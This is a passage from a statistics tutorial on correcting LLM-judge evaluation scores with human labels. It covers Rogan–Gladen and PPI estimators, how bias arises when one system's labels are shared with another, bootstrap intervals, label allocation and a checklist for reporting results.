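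Part of that pattern would appear even if the metric treated all systems equally, since score maps also depend on a system's quality. But the raw metric averages also ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th and ONLINE-M last, while people ranked ONLINE-M 12th. A difference in average quality doesn't easily explain that reversal. With judges that compare two systems directly, the problem arises for each pair of systems. Deriu and colleagues had to estimate a metric's errors separately for each pair, and left the transfer of error rates between pairs to future work.

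### How a small mismatch grows

When the labels come only from A, the corrected score for A remains sound and all the bias falls on B. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A. Compared with what A's rates predict, the judge accepts an extra θB × Δq1 of B's outputs because of the difference in sensitivity, and (1 − θB) × Δq0 fewer because of the difference in specificity. The correction then divides this excess by the J measured on A, written JA:

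bias in θ̂B = [θB × Δq1 − (1 − θB) × Δq0]/JA.

In the near-tie, suppose the judge's sensitivity on B is 0.95 instead of 0.90. It then accepts 69% of B's outputs, the same as for A, and A's true 5-point advantage disappears from the comparison. If its specificity on B is also 0.65 instead of 0.70, it accepts 71%, and the shared correction puts B ahead by 3.3 points. More labels from A would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

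Fiedler tests the effect in two simulations where system B is truly 5 points better than system A. The judge's sensitivity equals its specificity on each system, and its J is higher on B by ΔJ.

The first simulation varies J on system A and holds ΔJ at 0.05. The raw difference is biased throughout, though only slightly when the judge is good. Intervals from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction cover the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and coverage drops further as J falls. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections remove much of the bias but are often too imprecise to be competitive. PPI++ with labels from both systems keeps coverage near 95% over the whole range.

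The second simulation fixes J at 0.3 on system A and raises ΔJ from 0 to 0.3. Even at ΔJ = 0, the raw difference is biased, averaging 1.5 points instead of 5. The shared correction's bias grows steadily with ΔJ. At ΔJ = 0.3, it has more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores, while PPI++ remains fairly stable. With this ΔJ, if the systems are right 70% and 75% of the time, the judge would accept 56% of A's outputs and 65% of B's. Dividing the raw gap of 9 points by A's J of 0.3 would give 30 points, although the true gap is 5.

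These simulations suit PPI++ because its labels are a random sample of each system's outputs. They isolate the harm from sharing labels but can't show how often real judges differ this much between systems.

### The sign reversal in biology

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels, so Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy.

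A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were a product already in use and Gemma 3 were a possible replacement with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same number of labels, but they covered both models on half of the calibration questions. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many labels. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

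| Subject, judge | True | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
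| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3. The raw scores already wrongly favoured Qwen by 12.7 points, and the correction divided that gap by 0.38, making it 2.6 times as large.

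The maths results are a better warning for everyday work, because nothing looked badly wrong. Qwen and Gemma 3 were practically tied, but the shared correction made one look clearly better. Mistral Large's J was 0.52 on Qwen and 0.40 on Gemma 3, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Its sensitivity and specificity were each about six points lower on Gemma 3. According to the bias formula, this lowers Gemma 3's corrected score by 5.4 points, which is most of its actual error of 7.3 points.

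PPI++ did well in maths, but in biology its estimates were about nine points too high. Fiedler treats this as a sign that even PPI++ works poorly with very poor judges. An unlucky split seems more likely, because with a weak judge PPI++ relies mainly on the average of the labels, which is unbiased however bad the judge is. Both judges were also tested on the same split, so their two errors amount to little more than one observation. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the split, because it was already present in the raw test scores.

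Raw scores can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored Gemma 3 at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled almost exactly, but no one could have detected them from the judge's scores alone.

### Checking the rates before sharing them

Because of these results, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference ΔJ, each with a confidence interval. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing labels, but one that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe.

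ΔJ can also miss bias when a judge is more lenient towards B, because the judge's higher sensitivity and lower specificity on B can cancel in J. In the near-tie above, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on B has J = 0.6 on both systems, yet the bias is 8.3 points. Something close to this happened in Engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen and its sensitivity was about 6 points higher. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction was off by almost 20 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem, since the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero.

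Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check for methods that map judge scores to expected labels. The evaluator fits the map on one system's outputs, labels a small sample of outputs from each of the other systems, and tests whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If the test fails for a system, the evaluator either collects enough labels to refit the map for that system or makes no claim about its absolute quality. In their Chatbot Arena experiment, the map passed the test on a near-copy of the original system, a system with a stronger model and a system with a different prompt. It failed on a system designed to be unhelpful, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions.

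Such a check catches large failures, but comparing nearly tied systems takes many more labels. For a judge like the one in the running example, an average difference computed from 50 labels has a standard error of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point bias with 80% probability would take about 460 labels on system B, enough that there would be little reason to reuse A's labels.

### Labelling both systems on the same inputs

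Gao and colleagues avoid the assumption by having people label both systems' outputs for the same m inputs. They then apply PPI to the differences. For each input, let D be the human label for A minus the one for B, and let G be the same difference in judge scores. The estimate is

mean of D, labelled inputs + λ × (mean of G, unlabelled inputs − mean of G, labelled inputs).

If the judge favours B, it does so on both the labelled and unlabelled inputs, so the subtraction removes the effect. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge's error rates on the two systems are very different. The formulas for the best weight and the variance are the same as for a single system, with D replacing the human label and G replacing the judge's score.

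In the near-tie, 200 labels cover both systems' outputs for 100 of the 1,000 inputs. The estimated difference between the systems has a standard error of 4.8 points with the human labels alone and 4.3 with paired PPI. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction reduces it to 3.2 if the judge has the same error rates on both systems. But if the judge's acceptance rate on B differs by more than 1.7 points from what A's error rates predict, the shared correction has a larger mean squared error than paired PPI. A three-point difference in the judge's sensitivity between the systems is enough to cause this.

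Gao and colleagues tested paired PPI on six data sets from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 translation systems. They treated the full set of human scores as the truth and ran 1,000 trials per setting, each with 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. They usually used MetricX, a trained translation metric. Across the system pairs, paired PPI consistently detected true differences more often than the human scores alone. With GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, nominal 95% intervals from the metric's scores alone covered the true difference only about 30% of the time. Paired PPI with the same metric had coverage close to 95%, and its intervals were narrower than those from the human scores alone.

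They also calculated how much the variance increases when different inputs are labelled for each system. With PPI, the average increase was 11% on the 2023 English-to-Chinese data and 167% on the 2022 English-to-Russian data. The variance rose for at least 92% of the combinations of system pair and metric in every data set. With human scores alone, the average increase ranged from 16% to 181%. Some inputs are hard for every system, and comparing answers to the same input removes that shared difficulty.

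The gain from pairing is smaller with PPI because metrics correlate less with human scores on differences between two systems' outputs than on single outputs. On the 2024 Czech-to-Ukrainian data, the average correlation was 0.43 for single outputs and 0.25 for differences. The share of labels that a metric saves is roughly the squared correlation, so a metric with a correlation of 0.25 saves about 6%. In many comparisons, choosing the same inputs for both systems will therefore save more labelling than adding a metric.

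One set of labelled inputs can be used to compare any number of systems, as long as people label every system's output for each input. Estimating λ separately for each pair of systems can make the differences inconsistent, so that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C does not equal A's lead over C. Using the same λ for all pairs prevents this but loses some precision.

Paired PPI still uses the same labels to estimate λ and the mean difference, which makes the stated variance too low in small samples. Gao and colleagues write that they "do not address this issue in the present work." In their simulations with two equally good systems and 20 labelled inputs, a one-sided test had a false positive rate of 7% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. When they supplied the true variances and covariance, the rate was 4% to 5%.

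They also offer a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences and re-estimates λ each time. Its error rate stayed near 5%. However, it assumes that the human and metric differences are jointly symmetric around their means, and it gives a p-value instead of an interval. To get an interval from a small sample, an evaluator can fix λ in advance or use cross-fitting on the differences.

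## Planning the labels and computing the interval

Whether the same labels can safely calibrate the judge and measure the system depends largely on how the outputs to label are chosen. A random sample of the scored outputs works for both. Other samples can be useful, but each suits only some of the estimators, and the interval has to account for the sampling method and the reuse of the sample.

### Calibration sets balanced by class

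Researchers can aim for fixed numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, such as 100 of each, instead of sampling at random. Such a set is useful for estimating the judge's error rates, but its average label doesn't measure the system's accuracy because the chosen numbers determine it.

In the running example, where θ = 0.6, a 50/50 set gives a human-only estimate of 50%. The judge accepts 60% of the balanced set and 66% of the scored set, so PPI adds six points and gives 56%. PPI++ gives that six-point difference less weight and ends up at about 54%. Only Rogan–Gladen gives 60% on average. For any weight, the bias is

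(share correct in the calibration set − θ) × (1 − λJ),

which is zero when λ = 1/J. The large weight that makes Rogan–Gladen noisy is also what protects it here.

Lee and colleagues look for the split of labels between the two classes that makes the Rogan–Gladen interval shortest. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Label a pilot set of, for example, 10 correct and 10 incorrect outputs. Estimate q1 and q0 from it, adding one success and one failure to each count.
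2. Divide one error rate by the other to get κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1).
3. From a total of m labels, give m1 = m/[1 + (1/p̂ − 1)√κ] to correct outputs and the rest to incorrect ones.
4. If either number is below the pilot's, raise it to the pilot's.

Suppose the judge accepts 9 of the 10 correct pilot outputs and rejects 7 of the 10 incorrect ones. The adjusted rates are 10/12 and 8/12, so κ = 2. With p̂ = 0.66 and 200 labels, the algorithm allocates 116 labels to correct outputs and 84 to incorrect ones.

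In simulations by Lee and colleagues, this allocation gave shorter intervals than an equal split. They did not compare it with a random sample, which is a stronger baseline. For Rogan–Gladen, the best ratio of incorrect to correct outputs in the labelled set is the system's ratio multiplied by √[q0(1 − q0)] / √[q1(1 − q1)]. A random sample has the system's ratio on average, and the multiplier is 1 if sensitivity equals specificity. For a system that is right 10% of the time, with the running example's judge, 200 labels and 1,000 separate test outputs, the standard error is 7.3 points with an equal split, 6.3 with the algorithm (using the same pilot) and 5.8 with a random sample.

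Balancing can also waste labels, because nobody knows an output's class until someone labels it. In the running example, finding 100 incorrect outputs takes about 250 labels, and around 150 of those will be for correct outputs. It is better to keep all 250, since together they are close to a random sample and their average is close to 60%.

The algorithm makes more sense when the evaluator knows the classes in advance, as with programs that contain planted bugs.

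With graded labels, the correction needs many more error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 items into six grades, which involves 30 separate probabilities instead of two. They used 200 labels to correct its counts. For the "weak accept" grade, which truly had 250 items, the correction reduced the average count from 312 to 265. But the corrected count varied about five times as much from run to run as the judge's original count. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used grades.

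### Selection with known probabilities

Evaluators may also choose what to label based on the judge's verdicts, for example by sending annotators 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs. The share of correct outputs in each group is then a sound estimate for that group, but sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from the 200 labels are not sound. In the running example, about 82 of the accepted outputs and 18 of the rejected ones would be correct. Weighting these shares by the judge's acceptance rate gives 0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.60. The directly calculated sensitivity and specificity would both be about 0.82, and using them in Rogan–Gladen would give 75%.

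Reweighting corrects this. The scored set contains about 660 accepted outputs, so each had a 100/660 chance of being selected for labelling, and each labelled one represents 6.6 outputs. Each labelled rejected output represents 3.4. With these weights, estimated sensitivity returns to 540/600, or 0.9, and every estimator again targets 60%.

Landesberg and Narayan give the general form for an estimator that predicts the human label from the judge's score. If μ̂(F) is the prediction and e is the probability of selecting an item for labelling, the estimate is

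(mean of μ̂(F), scored set) + (1/N) × (sum of (Y − μ̂(F))/e over the labelled items).

The choice of which items to label may depend on anything known beforehand, such as the judge's score or the output's length or topic. Every item needs a known probability e of being labeled, and e must be above zero. If annotators saw only rejected outputs, we can't estimate how often the accepted ones are correct by weighting the labels. Very small probabilities are also risky, because a labeled item with e = 0.02 counts as 50 items.

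A quota of 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs can't be reweighted if nobody recorded how many outputs people looked at. The probability of selecting a correct output is 100 divided by the number of correct outputs, which is the quantity to be estimated. Hand-picked examples can't be reweighted either, because they have no selection probabilities.

### Deciding whether to use a judge

Lee and colleagues ask when a fixed number of labels is better spent on correcting a judge than on measuring the system directly. With a very large scored set and many labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a variance no higher than the human-only estimate when

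θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × q0(1 − q0) + θ × q1(1 − q1)] / J².

The judge in the running example does not meet the condition, because the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.38. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% to meet it even in the most favourable case, θ = 0.5. If both are 90%, the condition holds for θ between 0.17 and 0.83.

Lee and colleagues then measured seven current LLM judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, another instruction-following benchmark.

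This result reflects the limits of Rogan–Gladen more than the quality of the judges. The condition is the Rogan–Gladen threshold, a squared correlation r² of at least one half. At one half, Rogan–Gladen gains nothing from the judge, but the efficient estimator from the section on joint estimation halves the variance, which is equivalent to doubling the number of labels. With a random calibration set, a judge that fails the test of Lee and colleagues can therefore still be well worth using.

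Cost sets a more relevant limit. The efficient estimator's variance formula rearranges to

Var(Y) × [(1 − r²)/m + r²/N].

In the running example, an interval of ±5 points requires about 370 human labels without the judge, about 265 if the judge scores 1,000 outputs, and about 230 if it scores 10,000.

Landesberg and Narayan derive a square-root law for dividing a budget between labels and judge scores. The same reasoning, applied to this variance, shows that the best share of scored outputs to label is √[(1 − r²)/(c × r²)] when a human label costs c times as much as a verdict. For c = 100 and the running example's judge, that share is 13%. The judge is worth its cost only if the correlation r exceeds 2√c/(c + 1), which is 0.20 for c = 100 and 0.47 for c = 16, the ratio in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment. The running example's judge exceeds both thresholds with a correlation of 0.62, while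 the weakest judge in the Chatbot Arena test by Chen and colleagues is below both at about 0.14.

### A bootstrap for overlapping sets

A bootstrap imitates repeating a study by drawing new data sets, with replacement, from the original. It suits shared labels because the computer can repeat every use of a label in each new data set, so nobody has to work out the covariances. The version below is Landesberg and Narayan's, with small changes to cover the other estimators.

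1. Make a table with one row per scored output. Each row holds the input that the output answers, the judge's score and the human label, if there is one.
2. If the method uses cross-fitting, assign the folds now, and put all outputs from one input in the same fold.
3. Draw inputs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Each draw brings along all the rows for that input.
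4. Recompute everything that came from the labels, including error rates, the weight and any map from judge score to human score. Average the judge's scores over all the rows, labelled or not.
5. Calculate the estimate. When comparing systems, calculate the difference between them from the same draw.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 2,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

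A labelled output that appears twice in a draw counts twice in both the judge's mean and the correction. The draws therefore reproduce the covariance that the usual formula omits when the sets overlap.

Drawing whole inputs matters when several outputs share an input. Suppose 1,000 outputs come from 200 inputs, five each, and scores for two outputs from the same input have a correlation of 0.3. Drawing outputs one by one would give a standard error for the mean score that is about two thirds of the true one, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 81% of the time.

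Refitting in step 4 makes an even bigger difference. If every draw reused the original error rates, the Rogan–Gladen standard error in the running example would be 2.5 points instead of 4.2, and coverage would fall to about 76%. A cut-off chosen using the labels also needs to be chosen again in every draw. A fine-tuned judge would need retraining in every draw, which is usually too expensive, so a separate set of measuring labels or cross-prediction is more practical.

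The folds in step 2 must be assigned before the draws because a draw contains duplicates. If ten folds were assigned afterwards, about 59% of the labelled rows in a left-out fold would have a copy in the training folds. A flexible judge could memorise those copies and appear more accurate than it is. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (2026) avoids this in a medical setting with a bootstrap that resamples whole patients, repeats both fitting stages each time and keeps the original division into folds, so all copies of a patient stay in the same fold.

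For simple estimators, 500 draws may be enough. In the tests by Landesberg and Narayan, coverage with 500 draws was within two points of coverage with 2,000 in all eight settings.

### Resampling the two sets separately

Fiedler resamples the calibration and test items separately. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) does the same with labelled and unlabelled data, and shows that the method extends PPI to other quantities, such as medians, without a new variance formula. Resampling separately is correct in both cases because the two sets share no items.

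In the running example, an evaluator could likewise draw 200 outputs from the labelled ones and 800 from the unlabelled ones, then average the judge's scores over all 1,000. Each labelled output drawn then affects both the correction and the judge's mean. It would be a mistake to draw 200 from the calibration set and, independently, 1,000 from the whole scored set, because a labelled output could then affect the judge's mean without affecting the correction, which removes the covariance between them. The Rogan–Gladen standard error would be 5.0 points instead of 4.2, as it is with the usual formula. For a judge with a compressed grading scale, the same mistake would make PPI's interval too narrow.

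A bootstrap also has to keep each item's human label and judge score together. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) studies regressions that use machine-made labels in place of a true yes-or-no variable. A bootstrap that treats the machine labels as the truth reproduces the bias from this substitution only under a strong independence assumption, so the paper proposes generating the true and machine labels jointly.

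### Where the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap can only resample the mistakes already in the sample. If the judge rejected all 20 incorrect outputs in a calibration set, its specificity is 100% in every draw, so the interval includes no uncertainty about specificity. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect outputs would still reject all 20 about 12% of the time. Lee and colleagues' interval handles this better because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

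With few labels, a draw may also lack one class. If 2 of 20 labelled outputs are incorrect, about 12% of draws contain neither of them, so the formula for specificity divides by zero. Landesberg and Narayan redraw whenever a draw has fewer than 30 labels. This rule almost never applies with 200 labels, but with 35 labels among 1,000 outputs it would discard about one draw in six. Those draws have the least certain estimates, so discarding them tends to make the interval too narrow.

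Rogan–Gladen also has a problem when J is near zero, because Ĵ can change sign between bootstrap draws. For Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's biology answers, Fiedler estimated J at 0.09, with a bootstrap interval from −0.06 to 0.25. About one draw in nine would give a negative Ĵ. In those draws, a higher acceptance rate lowers the corrected estimate, so the percentiles mix two opposite corrections.

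Lee and colleagues show that with a balanced calibration set and equal error rates q, Rogan–Gladen has less bias than the raw score once m exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)². For q = 0.55 that is 110 labels, but at θ = 0.5 the standard error would still be about 47 points, so the guarantee about bias is of little use here.

Fiedler advises treating all estimates with more caution when J is low instead of switching to another estimator. That seems too pessimistic for a single system with a random calibration set, where the human-only estimate is always available.

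A bootstrap interval also leaves out the effect of choices that are not repeated in each draw. For example, if someone reworded the judge's prompt after reading the labels, every draw uses the reworded prompt.

### A simulation before buying labels

Whoever runs the evaluation can test the whole plan on simulated data before paying anyone to label. Large-sample formulas are least reliable in small studies, which are also the quickest to simulate.

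1. Write down plausible values of θ, q1 and q0, based on a pilot or an earlier system. Include a pessimistic set.
2. Generate N human labels, and a verdict for each using the assumed error rates. If several outputs will share an input, make their labels and verdicts correlated.
3. Hide all but m labels, choosing them exactly as the real study will.
4. Run the planned analysis from start to finish, with every step that uses the labels.
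5. Record the interval's width and whether it contains the assumed θ. The average of the N generated labels is the wrong target, unless those N outputs are all that the evaluation is about.
6. Do the same for the human-only interval.
7. Repeat 2,000 times for each set of values. The standard error of a coverage near 95% is then half a point.

If coverage is too low, the person running the evaluation can try a fixed weight, a different interval or more labels. If the interval from human labels alone is just as narrow as the one that also uses the automatic judge, the judge isn't needed.

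Two cases with known answers help catch programming errors. With the running example's numbers and overlapping sets, the usual Rogan–Gladen formula should give about 98% coverage. When every output is labelled, PPI and Rogan–Gladen should both return exactly the average human label.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the simulation takes little computing. With 500 bootstrap draws, it needs a million short calculations per set of values. It isn't practical for a judge that needs retraining each time, and invented verdicts can't be used to measure how much a real model would overfit. A fully labelled data set from an earlier study can help measure this. The researcher hides most of its labels, runs the analysis and compares the result with the average over all the labels.

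### Choosing a remedy and reporting the result

The table assumes a random calibration set except in its last row.

| Use of the labels | Main effect | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items also count in the judge's mean | Wrong standard error, usually too large for yes-or-no verdicts | Variance formula with the overlap, or a bootstrap of whole items | A little computation |
| System quality and judge error rates | No harm if each judge score counts once; otherwise an interval that is too narrow | Joint estimation, with labelled items left out of the judge-only count | One subtraction |
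| System quality and the weight λ | Small bias, and a standard error that is too small with few labels | A weight fixed in advance, a regression interval or cross-fitting | Some precision, mostly below 50 labels |
| Training the judge and measuring its error | Bias, and an interval that can be far too narrow | Separate measuring labels, or cross-prediction | Fewer labels for each job, or dozens of training runs |
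| Choosing a judge and reporting its accuracy | Reported accuracy too high, by about seven points for the best of 20 equal, independent judges on 100 labels | Fresh test labels, or nested folds | More labels, or repeating the choice in every fold |
| Correcting one system with another's labels | Bias that can reverse a comparison | Labels for both systems on the same inputs | Half as many inputs for the same number of labels |
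| Estimating quality from a set balanced by class | Estimates pulled towards 50%, except with Rogan–Gladen | Rogan–Gladen over the whole scored set | A wider interval, and reliance on stable error rates |

When an evaluation combines several of these uses, fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, cross-fitting the weight doesn't correct for a prompt that someone tuned on all the labels.

Readers can check most of this themselves if the published evaluation answers the questions listed in the first section, such as how the evaluators chose the items and what the labels influenced before the final run. It should also include the following:

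- The selection probabilities, if these varied, and the number of outputs that people labelled but the evaluators left out.
- The four counts of human label against verdict, and the judge's acceptances among the unlabelled outputs. In the made-up draw these are 113, 13, 22 and 52, plus 524 out of 800. From these numbers a reader can recalculate every estimate for a single system in the running example.
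- How the evaluators calculated the interval. For a bootstrap, this means what they resampled, which steps they repeated and how many draws they made.
- The human-only estimate and its interval, if the labels are a random sample.
- For comparisons, the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system whose outputs people labelled.
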